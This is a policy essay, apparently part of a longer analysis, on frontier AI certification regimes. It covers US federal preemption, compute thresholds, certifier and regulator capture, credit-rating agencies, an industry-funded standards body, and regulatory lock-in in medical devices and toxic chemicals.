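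The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the preemption clause in Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. The summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would remove existing duties or only prevent further ones.

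The act would require a developer with $4 billion in revenue and $9 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo an annual audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. It would not require an IVO to judge whether the plan is good enough, and section 9(b) would prevent states from requiring this.

The clause would probably spare the schemes in Connecticut and California, because they don't impose any obligation on developers. But it would stop both states from making certification for catastrophic risks compulsory, which is the step that supporters of the rival view are counting on. Ceiling preemption fits premise 4 better than any liability shield does, because it makes a stronger state law invalid, whereas a shield makes the law less effective or gives firms a reason to fight it.

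### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules that developers can follow everywhere. TechNet warned that the certification schemes in California, Connecticut and Ohio could adopt technically incompatible "best practices". Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example of conflicting rules from online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

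Incompatible rules are a better argument for preemption than the cost of repeated audits. If an audit costs $2 million and ten states each require their own, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.2% of that revenue on audits. CCIA has estimated that preempting state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little evidence about the few that apply only to frontier developers.

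Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, argued in the same debate as Schruers that states can test different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He objected to a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's summary of the FRONTIER Act gives no end date for section 9(b), so the successor might be worse in this respect, even though it covers fewer kinds of state law.

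State bills can fail even without preemption. Fiefia's AI transparency bill passed a House committee without dissent in 2026, but the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate.

On November 19, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that switched to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the act would survive. The change came just after Democrats won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the original bill to two committees in July. Any version that doesn't pass before the new Congress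 begins in January will have to be reintroduced.

A federal floor, which states could exceed, would remove most of the preemption worry, but courts would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. That could be hard if, for example, a state required audits twice as often but let developers keep the results secret. Developers would still face different rules in different states, so a floor would provide much less of the uniformity that the industry wants.

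### Thresholds that age

Lawmakers can also lock in a scheme by writing a fixed number into it. The FRONTIER Act applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model that now needs 10²⁶ operations with only an eighth as many. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the act would not cover it.

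The act seems written with this problem in mind, since it requires the official in charge to consider improvements in algorithms when setting the thresholds. But the official can only raise the thresholds, and lowering them would take a new act of Congress. Allowing increases is sensible, because cheap computing could push many harmless models over the thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for its strictest rules on general-purpose models, lets the European Commission raise or lower that number.

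A fixed number lets a developer tell whether the law applies to it without arguing over how dangerous its model is, and lets officials enforce the rule quickly. In supporting SB 813, the Alliance for Secure AI argued that statutory requirements on more technical questions could be obsolete before they took effect. The enacted law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to review its criteria for certifiers regularly. An earlier draft required a review at least once a year, but the Assembly committee relaxed this to avoid a constant cycle of reviews.

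### Europe's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies. It requires a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, to be suitably accurate and robust, but doesn't say exactly how a developer should show this. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write standards that do. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

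The presumption saves time for both sides. A small company gets a list of things to do, and a regulator doesn't need to work out from scratch whether each product is robust enough. A developer can still choose another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law. But these benefits depend on having a standard, and the standards organisations missed their original April 2025 deadline for the AI Act.

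Over time, meeting the standard may come to count in practice as obeying the law. If hundreds of companies have designed their testing around it, they have made the kind of sunk investment that Coate and Morris describe, and many will resist a stricter replacement. A regulator who thinks a compliant product falls short also has to explain why the standard isn't enough.

The European arrangement is still easier to tighten than a threshold that only a legislature can lower. The standards organisations can write a stricter standard without a new law. A member state or the European Parliament can object to an inadequate standard, and the Commission can withdraw the reference to it, which ends the presumption. National authorities can also order a company to fix a high-risk system that follows all the rules but still endangers people. The presumption applies to the AI Act's own requirements, so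 unlike the one in the April 2025 draft of SB 813, it doesn't require a court to presume that a developer took due care when an injured person sues.

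## Capture of certifiers and regulators

Officials may be unwilling to withdraw a weak standard or a bad certifier's licence if the people who run the scheme depend on the developers they oversee or have come to think like them. This is the institutional half of premise 4. A captured certifier passes models that it should fail, and its favourable reports give lawmakers little reason to replace the scheme.

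*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists 15 ways an industry can influence policy. The ones that matter most for certifiers work through money, information, shared staff and shared outlook.

### Four channels of influence

Money is the simplest channel. Suppose a certifier has five clients, each worth $10 million to it in future profit, so its licence is worth $50 million. One client's model deserves to fail, and there is a 50% chance that a client who fails will move to another certifier. Failing the model therefore costs the certifier $5 million on average. Passing it could cost the certifier its licence if the government finds out. Honesty pays only if

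(chance that the government finds out) × 50 > 5

which means a chance above 10%. With only two clients, each worth $25 million, the chance has to be above 25%. Delay makes things worse. If the penalty comes ten years later and the certifier discounts future money at 10% a year, losing the licence counts for only about $19 million today, and the two thresholds rise to 26% and 65%. Many people who test AI systems care about more than profit, but a scheme that is safe only in their hands is fragile.

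A regulator who takes no money from a company may still rely on it for information. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) includes the Boeing 737 MAX among its examples of failed public-private regulation. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. Boeing made a flight-control system more powerful late in the design, and the officials who set the pilots' training requirements didn't know about the change. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

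Shared staff are hard to avoid in AI because the leading developers employ so many of the experts. Clark and Hadfield hoped that a company's safety team might leave and set up as a private regulator, and gave the team at OpenAI, where Clark then worked, as an example. A tester who used to work for a developer, or hopes to, may go easy on it. But excluding such people has drawbacks too. According to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) because he had once worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, who later led the centre, resigned after about three months.

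Evaluators can come to share a developer's outlook without being paid or offered a job, because people tend to adopt the views of those they identify with, know socially or admire. An evaluator who trained alongside a developer's engineers may sincerely judge a risk acceptable because those engineers do. Conflict-of-interest rules can do little about this because the evaluator has nothing to declare.

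### What policy experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. For some of the mechanisms, the table gives the number of interviews in which experts identified each as important.

| Mechanism | What it involves | Interviews |
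|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering the discussion towards some problems and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and hearings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding or promoting researchers whom policymakers listen to | 10 |
| Information management | Choosing what policymakers get to know | 9 |
| Donations and gifts | Paying for campaigns or giving personal gifts | 4 |
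| Procedural obstruction | Stalling a committee or an agency | 1 |

Interviewees brought up control over ideas and facts far more often than campaign money. Most feared weak rules or no rules at all, whereas Stigler's classic account describes incumbents who want rules that keep rivals out. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly matter compared with "billion-dollar training runs". Another interviewee suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors up to their level.

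Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warn against making that accusation while the debates continue.

Interviews suit this subject because so much lobbying happens in private, but they can't measure how much any mechanism changes policy. The interviewer showed interviewees a list of mechanisms and asked which ones mattered, so the answers partly reflect the list. The researchers found interviewees through directories, searches and referrals, and did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

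The interviews also predate the main certification laws. No interviewee thought that companies were trying to change the structure of regulation, which in the paper includes federal preemption. A year later, preemption was one of the biggest fights in AI policy. The study is a good guide to what informed outsiders worried about in early 2024, but it provides very little evidence about whether an IVO would stay independent.

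### Competing private regulators

Clark and Hadfield designed their "regulatory markets" to get expertise from the private sector without letting companies regulate themselves. The scheme has four steps.

1. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those outcomes.
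3. Each company must buy oversight from one of them, but can choose which one and can switch.
4. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke a private regulator's licence.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and convenience, but not on safety, because the government sets the level of safety they must deliver.

Clark and Hadfield describe several ways a market of private regulators could fail. An industry with only two or three developers may be too small to support several regulators. One regulator might dominate, developers might find it expensive to switch, or the regulators might collude. The worst risk is that a private regulator might help its clients "cheat on government goals" to win their business. Clark and Hadfield suggest limits on market share, rules that make switching easier, and government checks backed by a real threat to revoke licences.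 Competitors might also expose a lax regulator, and a government should find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies.

They concede that regulation would be only as good as the government's ability and willingness to regulate. Their scheme therefore needs officials who can measure outcomes, which is much easier for car accidents than for rare disasters. Suppose a careful certifier's clients have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless one's clients have a 1% chance. The careless certifier has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without a catastrophe, so its record will probably look as clean as its rival's. The government would therefore have to judge the quality of the certifiers' tests, but the case for private regulators was that governments find this difficult.

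Hadfield and Clark have since revised the proposal, in 2023 and again more recently. In Hadfield's version, as AI Frontiers describes it, developers must still pay for oversight. The schemes that American states have adopted do not require this. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, points out that Fathom's model also lacks another safeguard in Hadfield and Clark's design, the private regulator's ability to impose real penalties without losing the client. Under Fathom's model, the regulator's only serious penalty is to withdraw certification, which ends its income from that client.

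### Freedman and Scholl on verification and politics

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from politics. In Scholl's account of his argument, elected officials would set the required level of safety, and technical bodies would check whether a model meets it.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, replies that vaccines are safe but have still become a political issue. This is a fair objection to the claim that Freedman's proposal would "insulate" testing from politics, but it applies equally to a government laboratory. CAISI's changes of leadership suggest that public testers may be even more exposed to political pressure. Freedman's proposal could therefore be an improvement even if it doesn't insulate testing from politics.

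Scholl's argument about incentives is much harder to answer. A builder would like a lenient fire inspector, but the people who buy the building want a strict one because a fire would endanger them. AI buyers have less reason to want strict inspection, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on strangers. Some may even prefer a developer that spends its money on features instead of safety. It then costs a certifier least to apply the minimum standard that the government will accept, quickly and at a low price. His main example of this outcome is the credit-rating agencies.

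### The credit-rating agencies

Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. They began in the early 1900s as a service to investors, who paid for the ratings. John Moody introduced the letter grades in 1909 for railway bonds. Around 1970, the agencies started charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

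In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial markets regulator, let brokers hold less capital against bonds that a "nationally recognized" agency had rated highly. It recognised Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. Other regulators then used these agencies' ratings in their own rules for banks, insurers and money market funds. As a result, bond issuers needed a rating from a recognised agency whether or not investors trusted it. The SEC published no criteria for recognition and approved few newcomers. Most of those later merged, and by the end of 2000 only the original three agencies were left.

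Issuers could also shop around. If an agency's employee thought that a package of mortgages didn't deserve the top rating, Scholl writes, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. Shopping inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of wrongly giving a risky bond the top grade. If the issuer can see all three opinions and pay for only the best one, the chance that the bond gets a top grade is

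1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

With five certifiers, the number that Connecticut allows, it would be 67%. Real certifiers' mistakes would overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's gave its top rating, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. Moody's and Standard & Poor's both comfortably survived the penalties, which came years later. Standard & Poor's paid about $1.4 billion to settle American government claims in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017.

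Issuers had paid rating agencies to rate ordinary corporate bonds for decades without a comparable disaster, so payment by issuers can't be the whole explanation. With mortgage bonds, a small number of banks brought the agencies a large share of the business, so losing one client hurt much more. The agencies' models of these bonds also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. AI certifiers would be in a similar position, with very few large clients and a product nobody fully understands.

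Congress made serious but incomplete reforms. It opened recognition to more rating agencies in 2006, and in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 it told federal agencies to stop relying on ratings in their rules. Federal agencies removed most of these references, but state insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital requirements, and many private contracts and investment funds still refer to them. The three big rating agencies still issue about 95% of outstanding ratings, only slightly less than before the crisis, although smaller agencies have done better in some markets, including mortgage bonds. Regulation is not the only reason the big three have kept their share, since investors value long records and comparable grades.

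An attempt to remove the agencies' legal protection went worse. Dodd-Frank ended an exemption, so the agencies could be held liable as experts for ratings included in a bond's official sale documents. The agencies then refused to let issuers include their ratings. But SEC rules required ratings in the documents for many asset-backed bonds, so new issues of those bonds couldn't go ahead. Within days, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it wouldn't enforce the requirement, and later extended this relief indefinitely.

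The refusal is a good example of lock-in because it didn't depend on lobbying. If a law required large developers to hire an IVO, and Congress later repealed the shield that the FRONTIER Act would give IVOs themselves, the IVOs could all decline to work. The government would then have to suspend the requirement, restore the shield or do the testing itself.

The agencies' history partly supports premise 4. They kept their privileged position for 35 years despite much criticism, but a crisis did lead to much stronger regulation. Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for AI because its worst accidents might be irreversible.

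### AI evaluators in 2026

AI evaluators already do much of what an IVO would do. They test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for attempts to get around restrictions. Most also face a similar conflict. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes how they sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. Nobody seems to have published reliable figures for the number of evaluators or their budgets. California may produce a partial count, since Governor Newsom signed a law in September 2026 creating a registry of evaluators.

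Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, said that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out of their reports. For evaluators, access can matter as much as money. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had said by 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it had accepted free model access and computing credits. A developer can still put pressure on an evaluator that charges nothing by offering it less access next time.

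More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking for standards for their own profession. They want evaluators to have full editorial control over their findings and to disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. They also want developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. This should make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient evaluator, because a group that overlooks a serious fault risks having another group find it.

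Demand for outside testers is rising quickly. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. With several of the largest technology companies hiring at once, experienced evaluators might be able to insist on better access and the right to publish, but a company that dislikes those terms could hire an ordinary consultancy instead.

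Compulsory audits may not stop companies from testing for show. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would, but Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that companies tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Both can be right if the law sets a demanding minimum.

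### A standards body paid for by the industry

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body for the most capable models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He was then chief executive of Google DeepMind and is now its chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The body would have federal oversight, a board that includes independent experts and open-source representatives, and funding mostly from industry. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them would become a condition of selling a frontier model in the United States.

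His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers under the supervision of the SEC. FINRA earned $1.62 billion in operating revenue in 2024, including $958.8 million in regulatory fees from member firms, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*. A former head of enforcement there has said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also reports an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, while SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG isn't neutral, because it sells advice to securities litigators, but that doesn't easily explain why FINRA restricted no firms at all.

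Hassabis's plan also leaves the certifier open to capture through its reliance on developers for information. He wants the first tests to be written in consultation with the developers whose models will be tested, and says the body should "eventually" build its own secret tests. Early consultation is probably unavoidable, since developers know the most about their models, but he gives no date for the move to secret tests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio made a similar complaint about the voluntary reviews and asked for a clear and precise plan for making them compulsory.

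By September, the government's role in the plan had shrunk. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation that the three companies were working on one together. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

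李's Chinese-language account of that report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives more detail. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as the planners call it, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and decide who qualifies as an independent auditor. Developers would then influence who may audit them and also pay for the audits. Candidates under discussion for scientific adviser include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both have the expertise such a body needs, and appointing them would tie it closely to an evaluator, a developer and a federal testing centre. The planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

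CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reports that Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers can agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that seeking such exemptions while lobbying for regulation could look like "moat digging" (Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026)).

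Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the three companies wanted federal oversight first. The White House had reportedly drafted an order for a public-private regulator, which stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further. The private body therefore filled an existing gap in oversight, and the companies did not use it to prevent a federal regulator. It could still prolong that gap if a later administration decides that the industry is regulating itself adequately.

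Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, called Hassabis's original framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In 2020, he and Hadfield had written that "private regulation of AI should not be controlled by corporations that profit from AI". Hassabis's July proposal can just about meet that test because it includes federal oversight and independent board members. Meeting it would be much harder for a body that three developers set up without the government.

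### Pooled funding, random assignment and insurance

Reformers have proposed three main ways to reduce the influence developers gain by paying their evaluators. One is for companies, perhaps with governments, to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, so that an evaluator that fails a developer's model doesn't lose that developer's fee. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, favours this, and Anthropic has endorsed it.

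But pooling doesn't protect evaluators from pressure by the industry as a whole. FINRA has pooled funding, and critics still accuse it of leniency. Whoever runs the fund also decides which evaluators get work, so developers could still pressure evaluators if they ran it. Tech Trenches proposes public money instead, which would remove that leverage but leave the budget to politicians who may want to cut it. None of these arrangements gives evaluators access to a model if the developer refuses.

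Assigning certifiers at random stops developers from shopping for a favorable opinion. In the earlier example, a developer that gets only one opinion has a 20% chance of an undeserved pass, rather than 49%. In 2010, the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to rate mortgage bonds and similar products. The final Dodd-Frank Act called for a study first, and the SEC never set up the system.

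Scholl objects that certifiers who are assigned clients at random, and so can't win them, have little reason to develop better tests, and competition to improve testing is the main attraction of private certification. A government could restore some of that incentive by assigning more work to certifiers whose tests find more real faults, but judging the tests well would again require public expertise. Random assignment also works poorly when only one or two certifiers can assess a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons.

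Under mandatory insurance, which AI Frontiers prefers, the insurer assesses the developer and pays if its assessment is wrong. This gives the insurer a strong incentive to prevent moderate harms, but only a weak one to prevent the largest. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and the policy covers up to $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million, so it would spend very little on preventing the disaster. A liability shield for developers would reduce even that payment, because the insurer pays only what the developer owes.

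Having money at stake doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, putting its own capital at risk. It misjudged those securities about as badly as the rating agencies had, and the American government had to rescue it.

The three remedies can work together. For example, a public fund could pay randomly assigned evaluators to assess the largest risks, while insurers handle ordinary accidents. But none of the remedies does much to prevent capture through shared staff or a shared outlook.

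### Whether certifiers would lobby for wider rules

Certifiers might support stronger regulation, because wider rules would bring them more work. Their support would depend on the kind of stronger rule the legislature is considering.

| Proposed change | Effect on certifiers | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| More developers must get certified | More clients | Support |
| The tests cover more harms | More work per client | Support |
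| A compulsory scheme raises its standard | More work per client | Support |
| A voluntary scheme raises its standard | More work per client, but some clients leave | Depends on how many leave |
| Victims can sue certifiers for careless work | Higher costs | Oppose |
| A public agency takes over the testing | Fewer clients or none | Oppose |

A voluntary scheme like Connecticut's can give certifiers a reason to resist higher standards that they would welcome if certification were compulsory. For example, if ten developers each paid $2 million for an audit and a higher standard doubled the price, the certifiers' income would rise from $20 million to $40 million under a compulsory scheme. Under a voluntary scheme, it would fall to $16 million if six developers dropped out.

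American accounting firms have behaved roughly as the table predicts, seeking more auditing but resisting interference with auditors. After a 2002 law required auditors to check many companies' internal financial controls, the profession opposed exempting smaller companies from those checks. It also fought a proposal to make companies change their audit firm every few years, which would have weakened the ties between auditors and clients. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the audit regulator dropped the idea.

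AI evaluators have so far been more public-spirited than this comparison suggests, since the letter of September 2026 included a call for tighter standards on evaluators themselves. However, most don't yet have a licence or legal shield to protect. The letter's demands could also shut out cheaper competitors, although that doesn't make them bad demands.

Strong public regulation need not threaten private evaluators. On November 10, 2026, the Australian government announced plans to create a regulator that could penalise frontier developers and to require those developers to allow independent evaluation of their models. The plan has no draft legislation yet and leaves important details open (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). If private evaluators did some of these evaluations, they would profit from a much stronger law than Connecticut's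 and have good reason to lobby for it.

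## What happened to narrow rules for medical devices, chemicals and ozone-depleting gases

In the late 1970s, the United States adopted narrow rules for medical devices, industrial chemicals and the gases that damage the ozone layer. The device rule is still the main route to market, Congress rewrote the chemicals rule after 40 years, and an international treaty overtook the ozone rule after nine. None was a voluntary certificate like Connecticut's, so the comparison with AI is loose. But it is still useful because companies have had decades to defend or abandon these rules, and AI certification is far too new to have a similar record.

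### Medical devices

Before 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally didn't review medical devices before they went on sale, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). That year's Medical Device Amendments sorted devices into three classes by risk. Congress intended the riskiest, Class III, to go through premarket approval, in which the manufacturer must prove that its device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

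Most other devices that need a review take a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. A new surgical mesh can therefore reach patients because it resembles an older mesh, even if nobody tested the older one in a trial. More than 80% of the devices cleared this way are in Class II, the middle class, according to Policy & Medicine's *Institute of Medicine Report Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), but some Class III devices have used the route too.

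Small differences can add up along a chain of predicates. If each new version of a device keeps 95% of the previous version's design, only about 60% of the original design is left after ten versions (0.95¹⁰). *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* examines this problem in a surgical robot and attributes it partly to the FDA's loose reading of terms such as "intended use", which let through heavily altered and even novel devices. An AI certifier that compared each model only with its predecessor would have the same problem.

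Almost all device manufacturers save money through 510(k). In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA charged about $540,000 to review a standard application for premarket approval and about $24,000 for a 510(k), and clinical trials can cost far more than either fee. But the route does little to protect established firms from newcomers, because a start-up can use a competitor's device as its predicate.

510(k) clearance also gives manufacturers little protection from lawsuits. Under Supreme Court decisions of 1996 and 2008, patients can generally sue over a device cleared through 510(k), whereas premarket approval blocks most such suits. Manufacturers that defend 510(k) are therefore defending a cheap and fast review, even though the stricter review would protect them better in court.

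The most serious challenge came in 2011 from the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government on health, after the FDA asked it to review the 510(k) route. Its committee concluded that the process "cannot be transformed into a premarket evaluation of safety and effectiveness" while it relied on equivalence (MedCity News). The committee wanted the FDA to replace 510(k) "as soon as reasonably possible" with a system that combined checks before and after a device goes on sale (National Law Review). It did not design that system, but advised the FDA to start by gathering the information needed to develop one (Endovascular Today, *Institute of Medicine Report Calls for Replacement of 510(k) Process*, 2011).

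AdvaMed, the industry's main trade association, said the report's conclusions didn't deserve serious consideration. The FDA arranged a public meeting but said it did not think 510(k) should be eliminated. In 2012, Representative Ed Markey proposed a much smaller reform, a bill that would have let the FDA reject a device modelled on one with a serious safety flaw, but it never got out of committee. The FDA later encouraged manufacturers to choose newer predicates but did not require it.

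About 99% of the more than 155,000 devices that the FDA has cleared or approved since 1976 came through 510(k), according to *Beyond the 510(k)*. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries by the end of 2024, and published counts suggest that well over 90% of them also came through 510(k).

It is hard to tell how much harm 510(k) has done. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* covers devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017.

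| Route | Devices | Recalled | Recalled for the most serious dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 28,246 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Premarket approval | 310 | 27.1% | 5.2% |

The stricter review handles the most dangerous devices, so these figures don't show that it makes devices less safe. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites figures that point the other way, in which the 20 companies responsible for most recalls recalled 17.8% of their 510(k) devices but only 1.6% of those with premarket approval. But those figures come from a count of about 900 premarket approvals a year, compared with 31 a year in the other study. The larger count probably includes approvals of changes to existing devices, which would make the recall rate look much lower. Neither comparison shows how the same devices would have fared under a different review.

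*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites more troubling evidence. In a random sample of 1,000 devices cleared through 510(k), only 17.5% had any published research. The review also reports that 4.3% of 510(k) devices had a predicate that was under recall at the time, the kind of case Markey's bill targeted. But it also cites researchers who argue that strict requirements could limit innovation, because premarket approval costs more and takes longer.

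The manufacturers opposed replacing 510(k), but it might well have survived without their opposition. The FDA was against eliminating it, and the committee had no replacement ready. The workload would also have been a serious obstacle. The FDA cleared about 2,825 devices a year through 510(k) between 2008 and 2017, so sending all of them through premarket approval would have multiplied the number of approvals by about 92. Nobody had proposed that, but any replacement that required real evidence of safety would have needed many more reviewers.

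The FDA can also tighten the rules for one type of device at a time. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates behind meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015, and called the 510(k) framework "not fit for purpose". In 2016 the FDA moved meshes implanted through the vagina to treat prolapse into Class III, and in 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling them. So 510(k) has not prevented stronger rules for individual products, but in this case they came only after many women had been injured.

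### Industrial chemicals

Congress began debating a general law on toxic chemicals in 1971. Industry and environmental groups both objected, and the debate stalled until lawmakers compromised in 1976, an election year, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. The resulting Toxic Substances Control Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk".

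The act was broad on paper, but it let the chemicals already in use, about 62,000 by the usual count, stay on the market without a safety review. A company that wanted to make a chemical missing from the EPA's inventory had to notify the agency first.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the EPA could demand safety data on an existing chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose a risk, which was hard to do without the data. In the act's first 15 years, the agency received test results for only 22 chemicals and finished assessing 13 of them, according to *Toxic Substances* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. To restrict a chemical, the EPA also had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would reduce the risk to a reasonable level, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* explains.

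Companies that made existing chemicals gained the most. They could keep selling without proving anything, while a rival with a new and possibly safer substitute had to go to the EPA first. Some of these makers had helped write the law. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Irving Shapiro, the head of DuPont, told a senior executive to work with Congress and the EPA on drafts. Shapiro later said the act was "a lot better" than it would have been if the industry had simply fought it.

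The big test was asbestos, which causes cancer and lung disease. In 1989, the EPA issued a rule phasing out most uses of it. Asbestos companies sued, and in 1991 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the rule. The court held that the EPA lacked "substantial evidence" for its choice and hadn't shown that a less burdensome measure would fail. By 2009, according to GAO, the agency had restricted only five existing chemicals since the act began, fewer than one in 10,000 of those grandfathered. The European Union and several other countries had largely banned asbestos by then.

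Companies that profited from the old rule blocked a stronger one in this case, but only because the act put a heavy burden of proof on the EPA and the court read the act strictly. The agency then largely gave up trying to ban existing chemicals. GAO repeatedly advised Congress to change the law, and the industry resisted the main reform bills of the 2000s.

By 2009, the American Chemistry Council, the industry's largest trade association, was publishing its own principles for reform. It later supported the bill that became the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act of 2016, which passed the House 403 to 12. Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, trace the reform partly to long-standing concerns about the old law. The new law dropped the "least burdensome" requirement and required the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals and decide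 whether each new chemical was safe.

Pressure from outside Washington probably explains much of why the industry changed its mind. States had passed many chemical laws, Europe had adopted a much stricter system in 2007, and large retailers such as Walmart had begun asking suppliers to remove certain ingredients. The old federal law generally blocked state restrictions only on chemicals that the EPA had regulated, and the EPA had regulated very few. Under the 2016 act, an EPA decision on a chemical prevents many new state restrictions on it, although older state laws remain in force.

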